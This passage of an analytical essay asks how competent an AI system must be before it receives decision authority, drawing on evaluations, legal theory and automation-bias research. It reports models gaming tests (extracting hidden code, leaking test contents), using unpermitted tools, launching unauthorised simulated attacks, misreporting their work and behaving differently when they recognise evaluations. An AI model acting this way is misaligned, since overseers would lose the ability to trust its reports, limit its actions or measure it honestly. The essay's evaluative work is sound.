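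Changing the software around an AI model can change how well it performs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on AI agents, treats the system under test as a combination of the model, its environment, the person or institution that delegates to it, and the "harness", the software that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently AI systems learn to solve unfamiliar puzzles. The model scored 99.9 per cent in a specialised harness but 62.7 per cent in the test's neutral harness. The higher score is therefore poor evidence of competence for a shop whose setup is closer to the neutral harness.

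### How reliability changes the verdict

Whether a system looks competent also depends on how often it has to succeed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, accounts for this with "time horizons". It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs an AI agent on each task, usually six times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success, and the 80 per cent horizon as the length at which it predicts an 80 per cent chance.

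In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, had a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that take a professional about 14 hours 30 minutes. For an 80 per cent chance, the estimate fell to about 1 hour 3 minutes. The model can therefore take on nearly two days of a professional's work or only about an hour, depending on the success rate required. METR corrected an error in its calculations the following month, which changed the exact values, but a small correction would not close the fourteenfold gap between the two estimates.

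Most grants of authority would need more than 80 per cent. Suppose the curve has the usual logistic form in the logarithm of task length. The odds of success at length *t* are then

*P*/(1 − *P*) = (*H*/*t*)ᵝ,

where *P* is the chance of success and *H* is the 50 per cent horizon. The two February figures imply that *β* is about 0.53. With that value, the horizon would be about 14 minutes at 90 per cent reliability and 9 seconds at 99 per cent. The last figure mainly shows how steeply the demand rises, since it extends the curve far beyond the data. METR declines to publish a 99 per cent horizon because an accurate one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort it badly.

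An AI system's reliability can vary widely among tasks of the same length, even at its 50 per cent horizon. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell the three groups apart in advance might safely delegate the first. Otherwise, the employer has to plan for the average success rate.

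OpenAI published a similar figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that on a test about real spreadsheets and reports, the model answered 62.5 per cent of questions correctly on all five independent attempts. If every question were equally hard, that would correspond to about 91 per cent on a single attempt. Someone who relies on the model every day will care more about the five-attempt figure.

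METR warns that its time horizons measure the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can safely work unattended. It adds that the people it times resemble new employees or freelancers with no background in the project, so a practised employee might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. The tasks are also cleaner than most work, because each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged their work as a whole.

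In May 2026 METR added that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November it published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the week is a 50 per cent horizon, the models would fail such tasks about half the time.

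Progress on such tests may also overstate progress at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data OpenAI released on its own staff's use of AI. The length of the real research tasks that AI could complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Naam is arguing against predictions of imminent superintelligence, and the data cover only a few months at one company. But for an employer deciding what to delegate, data from actual work are more useful than evidence that AI can complete longer tasks in tidy tests.

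### Persuading a panel of experts

Time horizons and failure counts require somebody to know what a correct result looks like. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposed a test for work where people cannot agree on that, including the work of a judge. He named it after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average human performers carry out the same tasks, and a panel of experts assesses the results without knowing whose they are. For questions of law, the contestants write judicial opinions, and retired judges report which ones persuade them. The program passes if it persuades them at least as often as the average human contestant does. (Whether an average performer is the right comparator is part of the question of how competent is competent enough.)

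Volokh chose persuasion as the test because lawyers often disagree about which outcome is fair, wise or correct, and a single lawyer may find several outcomes defensible. Each panel member must decide whether an opinion has convinced her that its result is right. This is a stricter test than rating legal craft, since readers sometimes rate an argument highly without being persuaded by it. Volokh thinks that someone whom a program keeps convincing cannot reasonably keep calling it a bad judge. He also thinks that a program able to write persuasive briefs would need little more to become a judge, because it could write the best possible opinion for each available outcome, estimate which would be most persuasive, and adopt that one.

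Volokh would test findings of fact differently. The contestants would watch recorded testimony from cases in which the organisers know what happened, perhaps because conclusive evidence came to light later. To pass, the program would have to find the truth as often as human judges do. His two tests fit Moor's distinction, since the program would show its competence through its record on verifiable facts and through its justifications on questions of law. For a first trial outside the laboratory, Volokh suggests arbitration between parties who agree to it. A consumer group and a business group could agree beforehand on a set of test cases and the range of results both would accept.

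One objection is that the reasons in a persuasive opinion may not be the reasons that produced the decision. Volokh wants an AI judge to offer reasons that support its decision, and admits that these might not match what went on inside the program. He replies that human judges are no different, since they often react to a case first and find an explanation afterwards, without being able to say with confidence what moved them. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even if an AI system accurately predicted how a good human judge would decide, its prediction would come from correlations among such things as patterns of syntax in legal texts. On this ground he concludes that AI judges are undesirable in concept, however far the technology advances. His argument resembles Weizenbaum's complaint about the bases on which computers decide.

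The objection is strongest as a point about evidence. People read justifications partly to learn how the decider will handle the next case, and a justification unconnected to what drives the decisions is a poor guide to that. Suppose the hospital's system tends to give beds to patients with long medical files, who are usually the sickest, but writes excellent explanations that mention only how sick they are. A panel could read a hundred of these explanations and approve nearly all of them without learning that the system would turn away a critically ill patient who arrives unconscious with no file.

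Volokh's comparison with human judges does not fully answer this, because people have long experience of how human judges go wrong and much less of how AI systems do. But the hospital can test the system by giving it the same case twice, changing only the length of the file, and seeing whether the decision changes. It can repeat this with thousands of cases and many other details. The test would not work on a human judge, who would remember the first version. If the system's decisions depend on its stated reasons and not on the details it labels irrelevant, the panel's approval becomes much better evidence, regardless of how the system works internally.

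### Competence in moral judgement

Some decisions that a system might take over require moral judgement, for which the standards are least clear. A panel like the one Volokh describes could compare an AI system's answers to moral dilemmas with people's answers. This would mainly test how well the system argues about considerations the question already sets out. It would reveal little about whether the system notices such considerations unprompted, which is one of the abilities Purves and his colleagues list. To test this, an examiner might include the important fact as a minor detail in a long, ordinary case file. For example, a £40 refund claim for a kettle might mention in passing that the customer's baby was burned by it, and a competent clerk would recognise that the injury matters more than the refund.

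METR's November update provides some indirect evidence. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, one task asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they performed worse than humans. Another asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Scoring philosophical arguments is relevant here because it requires judgement about reasons and no computer can check the answer automatically, though a model might do it badly and still make moral decisions well.

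The same report suggests why skill at programming may not carry over to other tasks. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training process rewards the successful ones. This works well in coding and mathematics, where software can check each answer. It is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. A hospital that wants a system to weigh one patient's pain against another's chance of survival should therefore not rely much on its coding scores.

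### Staying within the mandate

Even on tasks with clear answers, a high score may hide something that matters for authority. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The detected cheating rate was higher than for any public model that METR had evaluated on the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others it packed code into its intermediate submissions that would reveal the hidden tests. If METR counted such runs as successes, the model looked far more capable than if it counted them as failures. (METR had agreed to let OpenAI's communications and legal staff review and approve its post.)

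Competence is different from fidelity to mandate, which is the disposition to pursue the assigned purpose and stay within the granted scope. A system that reviews a shop's refund claims might identify every false claim by breaking into customers' email accounts. It would be highly competent but unfit for the job. A less competent system might misjudge one claim in ten but never access anything outside the shop's own records. Extra training could improve the second system's judgement without affecting its restraint, but better judgement about claims would not stop the first system from breaking into accounts.

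In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The Blaze's *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". She said it also fell short in how it reported its work to users. *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Origo, reports that during testing the model tried to use a tool or service it didn't have permission to use, and that it was more likely than its predecessor to mislead people about what it had or hadn't done.

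Origo traces part of the trouble to an improvement in the model, which OpenAI had designed to work more independently and not to give up easily when something got in its way. Persistence helps an agent get around the many obstacles that are accidents, such as a broken link or a missing file, but it does harm when somebody put the obstacle there to make the agent stop. A developer who rewards a model for finishing its tasks may therefore raise its competence while lowering its fidelity.

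Fidelity may also vary with the situation. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in a simulated, offline environment. The Blaze reports that the model developed and tested unauthorised attacks at a rate of 38.8 per cent, more than four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers changed the instructions to confine it to listed parts of the environment, it still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated targets outside them. Yet Origo reports that, according to OpenAI's own documents, GPT-6 Astra respected more restrictions overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings could be true if the model respects limits in most work but ignores them more often in hacking tasks, so a shop would want results from work like its own.

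Developers now test a model's conduct separately from its capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety testing, has sections on obeying restrictions and not deceiving users, apart from its assessment of dangerous capabilities. One test checks whether the model declines to exploit a honeypot, a planted temptation, while it works on difficult hacking problems. However, Zhu and Cai found that research on agents documents better choices and wider access to tools more often than better authorisation, checking and recovery.

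Misleading reports are especially harmful because they make the other evidence of competence unreliable. If the refund system describes a guess as a confirmed purchase, its record will look better than it is, and its justifications will contain a false premise. Zhu and Cai therefore call a system's success verifiable only if people can check it against evidence outside the model's own account. The shop could compare the system's reports with the payment log and the courier's delivery records.

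### When a model recognises a test

Language models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and may then behave differently than in real use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi's commentary on the system card for OpenAI's November models, quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. The newer model did about as well as the older one on most tests of its conduct, though it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Zvi suspects that the similar scores hide a decline, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. That is possible, but recognising a test does not by itself show that a model would behave differently outside one.

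Suppose the refund system exceeds its authority in 2 per cent of real cases, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Its failure rate under test is then only 0.2 per cent. If the shop runs 300 tests, the system has about a 55 per cent chance of passing them all. If it could not recognise tests, that chance would be only about 1 in 400. If the system passed every test, the shop would apply the 3/*p* rule and wrongly conclude that the failure rate was below 1 per cent.

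More tests of the same kind would not fix this, because the problem is the difference between tests and real work. More realistic tests help as long as the system cannot distinguish them from real work. A more reliable method is to let the system decide real claims and then check a random sample. The system cannot tell from a claim whether it will be checked, although a system that has information about the audits may handle every claim more carefully, which would presumably benefit the shop. For refunds, this method does little harm because the shop can correct most of the mistakes it finds. A hospital could begin by having the system record how it would allocate beds while managers continue to decide, but the system might detect that its choices had no effect. Once its choices do take effect, auditors may not discover that it wrongly refused someone a bed until that patient has died.

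## How competent is competent enough

A competence threshold needs a comparator, a decision-maker to measure the AI system against. Suppose an audit finds that a system gets 10 in every 100 difficult bed allocations wrong. The hospital cannot tell from that figure alone whether to let the system decide, because the person who would otherwise decide also makes mistakes. People who agree on the system's error rate may disagree about granting it authority because they have different comparators in mind.

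### Choosing a comparator

In the earlier example, managers chose well in 80 of 100 cases alone and in 83 with the system's advice, while the system itself chose well in 90. If the best manager chooses well in 93, the system does better than the average manager, even one who uses its advice, but worse than the best one. Conversable Economist's *the benefits and dangers of decision making by algorithm* (2025) relays Sunstein's warning that even if an algorithm does better than most people, some people will do better than the algorithm. The hospital can act on this warning only if it can identify its best manager and put her on duty. She is the right comparator only for the nights she works, because her skill doesn't help patients on other nights.

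Volokh's test for an AI judge compares it with the average human performer. That suits a court that assigns cases at random, since a defendant there can expect average judging. It would be too lenient if the program replaced a specialist court, and too strict if the alternative were a two-year wait for any hearing. The most defensible comparison is with whatever would happen if the system did not get the authority. Usually that is the present arrangement, but it may be an improvement the organisation could easily make. If managers allocate beds badly because they work double shifts, the hospital should compare the system with rested managers.

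Studies often use a more convenient comparison. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* in which the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI. They cite a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed about four times as many of 56 difficult cases as doctors did, but those doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The result shows that the system outperforms doctors working from memory, but a hospital needs to know whether it outperforms doctors who can look things up and ask for help.

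Lobel (2024) argues in *Automation Rights* that most debates about AI apply a double standard that favours people, because they list the technology's failures without comparing them with human failures. She would compare machines with people in six respects: how well each performs now, how widely it can provide the service, how far it can explain its decisions, how easily others can detect and trace its failures, how much it is likely to improve, and what liability applies to it. A less accurate system can still be the better choice. If a benefits office takes four months to answer claims and an AI system would take a day, many claimants would accept a slightly higher error rate.

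Lobel concludes from such comparisons that where AI outperforms people, the law should give people a right to demand it, require organisations to use it, and sometimes prohibit human intervention. Her best example is from aviation, where airliners may fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. She also supports the California governor's veto of a bill that would have required human safety operators in self-driving trucks, partly because a person who takes over might make a truck less safe.

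The aviation rule supports a narrower conclusion than Lobel's. Under that rule, the autopilot performs one well-understood task, holding altitude, while a trained crew stays in the cockpit. For trucks and cars, Lobel cites an official estimate that human error causes 94 per cent of serious crashes. A perfect driver might prevent that many, but an automated one may make errors of its own, so the estimate doesn't show how many it would prevent. A ban on human intervention is justified only if the system performs better by itself than with a person who can step in, which is a stricter test than outperforming a person working alone.

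### Why nearly reliable systems are dangerous

Lobel quotes with alarm the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's prediction that being "a lot safer than people" will not be enough for self-driving cars. Many specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have also reluctantly come to demand a large margin. They think an organisation should not generally use an automated tool for high-stakes decisions unless it makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient human expert, and they worry more about the person who is supposed to oversee the tool than about the tool itself.

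In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that even a highly motivated person cannot watch for rare faults for more than about half an hour. Overseers also lose the skills they would need to take over. Later research found that people grow complacent and check a system less the more often it is right. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Straits Times column, mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

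Improving a tool can make final decisions worse if its overseer becomes complacent. In a hypothetical case, a tool gets 20 per cent of cases wrong, but its overseer has learned to distrust it and catches 19 out of 20 errors, so 1 per cent of final decisions are wrong. The developer then cuts the tool's error rate to 5 per cent. The overseer relaxes and catches only half of the errors, which leaves 2.5 per cent of final decisions wrong. If the developer cuts the error rate further, to 0.5 per cent, the results will be better than they were at the start even if the overseer catches nothing. In this example, the dangerous range is in the middle, where the tool is accurate enough to make the overseer complacent but still needs close oversight.

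Human-factors research suggests three ways to avoid that range. An organisation can wait to use the tool until it is nearly perfect. It can divide the task, giving the tool sole charge of the parts it does almost perfectly and leaving the rest to people, as airports do when electronic gates check passports and officers search luggage. Or it can use a tool so obviously fallible that nobody relies on it, which may still be worthwhile if the tool uses information that people lack.

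However, complacency is an argument against relying on an overseer, not against letting the system decide alone. If a system is slightly better than any available person and runs without an overseer, human inattention can't make it worse. Lobel could accept all of this research and conclude that the overseer should be removed. Requiring a margin is more convincing where people must take over when the system fails. A hospital whose network goes down once a year needs managers who can still allocate beds, and managers who have not done it for eleven months may do it badly. According to the Straits Times column, airlines deal with this by having pilots fly by hand occasionally. A margin also makes sense when nobody is certain that the system is better.

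### A rule for delegating decisions

A simple calculation shows how error rates combine with what is at risk. Suppose an American insurer can let an AI system settle a claim or pay a person to review it. Let *p* be the chance that the system decides wrongly, *h* the chance that the decision is wrong when a person reviews it, *L* the loss from a wrong decision, and *c* the cost of a review. The expected cost is *pL* if the system decides and *hL* + *c* if a person reviews the claim. The system should therefore decide when *pL* < *hL* + *c*, or

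*L*(*p* − *h*) < *c*.

Suppose an insurer's system gets 2 per cent of claims wrong, human review reduces this to 1 per cent, and each review costs $25. If a mistake costs *L*, a review prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × *L*, which equals the $25 cost when *L* = $2,500. Below that amount the system should decide alone. For example, a review prevents only $5 of expected loss on a claim where a mistake would cost $500, but $200 where a mistake would cost $20,000, so the insurer should pay for review of the larger claim.

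If the system instead gets 1 per cent of claims wrong and the person 2 per cent, the left-hand side becomes negative, and the system should decide whatever the size of the loss. The saving from using the system grows with the loss, from $50 per claim when a mistake costs $2,500 ($25 in errors and $25 for the review) to $225 when a mistake costs $20,000. High stakes therefore make it more important to choose the more accurate decider, but they are not in themselves a reason to involve a person. Lobel is right that laws requiring a person whenever the stakes are high assume that the person is more accurate.

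The rule depends on accurate estimates, and an organization may estimate *L* in its own favor. A wrongly refused claim saves the insurer money, so an insurer that counted only its own losses would let an error-prone system refuse claims. *L* therefore has to include the policyholder's losses.

It is also easy to use the wrong *h*. What counts is the error rate of the whole arrangement after review, and a reviewer can add errors as well as remove them. If she catches a fraction *d* of the system's wrong decisions and wrongly overturns a fraction *f* of its correct ones, then

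*h* = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

In the example, a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the errors and spoils 0.2 per cent of the correct decisions lowers the error rate from 2 per cent to about 1 per cent. If a new version of the system has an error rate of 0.2 per cent and the reviewer performs exactly as before, she raises the rate to about 0.28 per cent, because there are now so few errors to catch that she introduces more than she corrects. The hospital's managers had the same problem on a larger scale when they treated the system's choices as advice.

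### What the rule leaves out

The insurer never knows *p* exactly. If it audits 300 of the system's decisions and finds 6 mistakes, its best estimate is 2 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under 1 per cent to about 4.3 per cent. At 4.3 per cent, human review becomes worthwhile at about $760 instead of $2,500. At the lower end, the system is as good as the reviewer, and review is never worthwhile. An insurer that cares only about average results could use its best estimate and accept being wrong in either direction. But the true rate is often more likely to be above the estimate than below it, because tests tend to be tidier than real work and a model may detect them. A mistaken estimate does more harm when the potential loss is larger. This is a reason to demand stronger evidence of competence for higher-stakes decisions, even if the required error rate stays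 the same. Doctors often take a similar approach when they judge whether a patient is capable of making a risky choice.

A wrong decision causes a smaller expected loss if it can be reversed. Suppose a wrongly refused claim costs the policyholder $20,000, but 90 per cent of such policyholders appeal and win, at a cost of $300 each. The expected loss from a wrong refusal is then 0.9 × $300 + 0.1 × $20,000 = $2,270, which is low enough for the system to decide. Without appeals, the loss would be $20,000, and the insurer should pay for a review. A cheap and effective appeal can therefore justify giving the system authority that its accuracy alone would not. But if many people with good claims never appeal, the insurer will underestimate the loss.

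When mistakes are reversible, each successful appeal also gives the insurer evidence about *p* while it can still correct the mistake. When a decision cannot be undone, that evidence comes too late to help the people harmed. This is a reason to wait for better information before delegating irreversible decisions, and the rule does not account for it because it covers only one decision at a time.

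Shared errors create a different problem. Suppose the insurer has 10,000 claims to settle, with a 2 per cent chance of error on each. If the errors are independent, it should expect 200 mistakes, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, so the total will almost certainly lie between 150 and 250. Now suppose one system settles all the claims, and there is a 2 per cent chance that it has a fault which makes every decision wrong. The expected number of mistakes is still 200, but the actual number will be either 0 or 10,000. If each mistake costs $2,500, independent errors will cost the insurer about $500,000. The single system's errors will probably cost nothing, but there is a 2 per cent chance that they will cost $25 million. The rule is based only on averages, so it treats the two arrangements alike. The insurer should not treat them alike if a $25 million loss would leave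 it unable to pay claims.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. If *ρ* is the correlation between the errors in any two of *n* decisions, the variance of the total is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

With 10,000 decisions, a correlation of just 0.01 between errors makes the standard deviation of the number of errors about ten times as large, 141 instead of 14. Human errors are correlated too, because clerks share training, instructions and prejudices. But 50 copies of one model may well all misread a new form in the same way, which 50 clerks are unlikely to do. Clerks who merely approve what the model proposes will repeat its correlated errors.

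An advantage of shared errors is that correcting the fault once fixes it for all later cases. This is part of Lobel's point when she compares machines with people on detecting failures and learning from them. The advantage depends on finding the fault early, which need not be expensive. If a fault affects 10 per cent of claims, a random check of 30 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one affected claim. At $25 per review, the check costs $750, whereas reviewing all 10,000 claims would cost $250,000. For shared faults, it is often better to review a random sample from every batch and hold back the rest until the results are in than to decide claim by claim whether to review, as the rule does.

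### When the reviewer stops trying

The rule also treats the reviewer's error rate as fixed, although in the model of Athey and colleagues she tries less hard as the AI improves. Suppose she starts approving almost everything, so that the error rate after review rises from 1 per cent to 1.8 per cent. The review still costs $25 but now lowers the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only for losses above $12,500. For claims between $2,500 and $12,500, review now costs the insurer more than it saves.

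In the model, an employer who needs the employee's effort is more likely to leave him the authority and to spend less on making the AI reliable. This resembles the human-factors advice about tools that nobody trusts, but the mechanism is different. In human-factors research, people stop paying attention because they trust the machine, whereas in the model they calculate that effort is no longer worthwhile. A bonus for each error found might therefore motivate a reviewer who makes that calculation, but it will not help someone watch a screen for eight hours. In an article published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), Athey said that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their jobs.

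### How well people check AI systems

Researchers have now run enough experiments to estimate what human approval adds. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI system performed separately and together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the system's output. The results are given as Hedges' *g*, which measures the difference between two average scores in standard deviations.

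| People and AI together, compared with | Difference (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The AI alone, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People alone, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

Where an AI system was already better than people, giving people the final say made the results substantially worse than the system's own. This is the relevant comparison for granting authority, because an organisation is unlikely to consider letting a system decide alone if people do the job better. Advocates of human oversight usually cite a different result, that people do better with an AI system than without one.

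Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. The likely explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, because spotting its mistakes takes the same skill as doing the task.

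The most useful overseer is someone who is better at the task than the system or has information it lacks. A manager who has just seen a patient get worse can correct an allocation that the system based on this morning's blood test, even if the system is better at reading blood tests.

The findings have limits. Most of the experiments used artificial tasks on the researchers' own platforms, and many used paid online workers instead of professionals. When people and AI perform about equally well, chance partly determines which scores higher, so comparing the combination with the higher scorer makes the combination look slightly worse than it is. The results also varied greatly between experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the difficulties of overseeing AI, notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

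*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of the 2024 review, found the same loss in newer data. Combinations beat people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 results, but fell short of the better of the two by 0.35 in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone. Fewer than one result in ten therefore included the comparison needed to decide whether to grant an AI authority. The loss seems to persist with generative AI, which the 2024 review hardly covered.

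### Trials with doctors

Emanuel and his co-authors rely heavily on the 2024 review when they argue that doctors who correct AI systems will soon make care worse. Two of the four have a financial interest in the conclusion. Medical Economics notes that Neal Khosla runs the company Curai Health, and that Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. Most of their medical evidence also comes from simulated cases. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, replied that doctors "have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want an AI model to treat them. His point concerns what patients want and doesn't address which arrangement makes fewer mistakes. A 2026 randomised trial, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, compared doctors who got the AI's opinion first with doctors who got it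 second. Both groups diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

Other trials deliberately give doctors wrong advice to measure automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one such trial, held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 doctors had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Despite their training and their freedom to ignore the advice, the doctors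 given errors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

Doctors who received the planted errors still put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent in the other group. If they did as well as the other group on the three unaltered cases, they were right on about 62 per cent of the altered ones. The system alone would have got all three altered cases wrong, assuming that each planted error changed the main diagnosis. On these assumptions, the doctors caught more than half of the errors. But errors were very common in the trial, so it cannot show how many the doctors would catch if the system were wrong once in 50 cases and had gone a week without a mistake.

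An experiment with mammograms comes closer to that situation because it let people build up trust first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced. Ten correct suggestions were apparently enough to make most of the least experienced radiologists abandon their own reading. The size of the drop may differ in ordinary practice, where errors are rarer and radiologists know more about the software.

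Explaining the AI's advice does not reliably help. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence ratings made a significant difference on average. A re-analysis of their data, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), suggests that explanations may work better if people also find out afterwards whether each decision was right. Without that feedback, reviewers can hardly learn when to trust a system.

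The design of the review seems to matter. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested one improvement in a trial where 72 doctors diagnosed six cases using advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in the advice for three of them. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a green, amber or red light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

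The light reflected the average accuracy rating from three AI models of different families, so part of the improvement in human review came from more AI. That part depends on the three models not sharing ChatGPT's mistake. If they make the same mistake, the light turns green and the doctor has even less reason to check.

### Laws that require a person

Governments have often required human oversight without checking whether it works. Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Some restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a restriction an agency can get round by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Others require that officials keep the discretion to override an algorithm. Seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

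Green concluded that most research contradicts these policies' shared assumption that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, usually with bad results. They detained more people, and in several studies they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, staff who screened reports of child abuse overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green's survey predates today's language models, but the later trials with doctors point to the same conclusion.

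Green and Lobel agree on much of this evidence but draw opposite conclusions. Lobel would remove the person where the machine does better. Green thinks that requiring human oversight makes people feel safe using bad algorithms and leaves the person who approved a decision to take the blame for it. He thinks officials who do not trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections should improve it or stop using it. They disagree partly about how good the algorithms are. Lobel's examples are mostly systems that she believes outperform people, while Green concentrates on government algorithms with high error rates and on decisions where individual circumstances matter.

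Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval. A hospital could produce that evidence by inserting known errors into the system's proposed allocations during a trial, then counting how many errors the managers catch and how many correct proposals they overturn. Lobel's position requires the same experiment, because nobody can justify taking away the managers' power to overrule the system without knowing whether they remove more errors than they add.

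## Having a stake in the outcome

When a refund system pays out £40 on a false claim, the shop loses the money and the clerk who might have caught the mistake may lose a bonus, but the system loses nothing. Tests of competence don't measure whether the decider has anything to gain or lose, and many people think this leaves out something important. They may have any of three arguments in mind. The argument from entitlement is that those who must live with a decision have a right to share in making it. The argument from incentives is that a decider who can lose by a mistake will take more care to avoid it. The argument from judgement is that only a being to which things matter can judge well. An AI system could meet the condition set by one of these arguments without meeting the others.

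### Which interests earn a say

Political theorists mostly discuss entitlement to a say in decisions through two principles. The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects, and the all-subjected principle gives one to everyone whom the decision binds. These are often different people. When a country dams a river, farmers across the border may lose their water although the country's laws do not bind them. A tourist has to obey those laws for a fortnight but has little stake in the country's pension reform. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that if the all-affected principle covers anyone whom any possible decision might affect, it gives everybody in the world a vote on everything.

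AI systems raise a different problem, about what sort of thing can have a claim at all. Under the all-affected principle, a candidate gets a say only if it has the right kind of interest and the decision can affect that interest. The refund system easily meets the last condition, since a ban on automated refunds would end its work. It arguably also has what the philosopher John Basl calls "teleo interests", which something has simply because its parts work towards an end. A tree has such an interest in sunlight, and the refund system may have one in settling claims. But a virus also has a teleo interest in making more viruses, and vaccination harms that interest. If a teleo interest were enough to earn a say, the measles virus would be entitled to a vote when a parliament debated a vaccination campaign.

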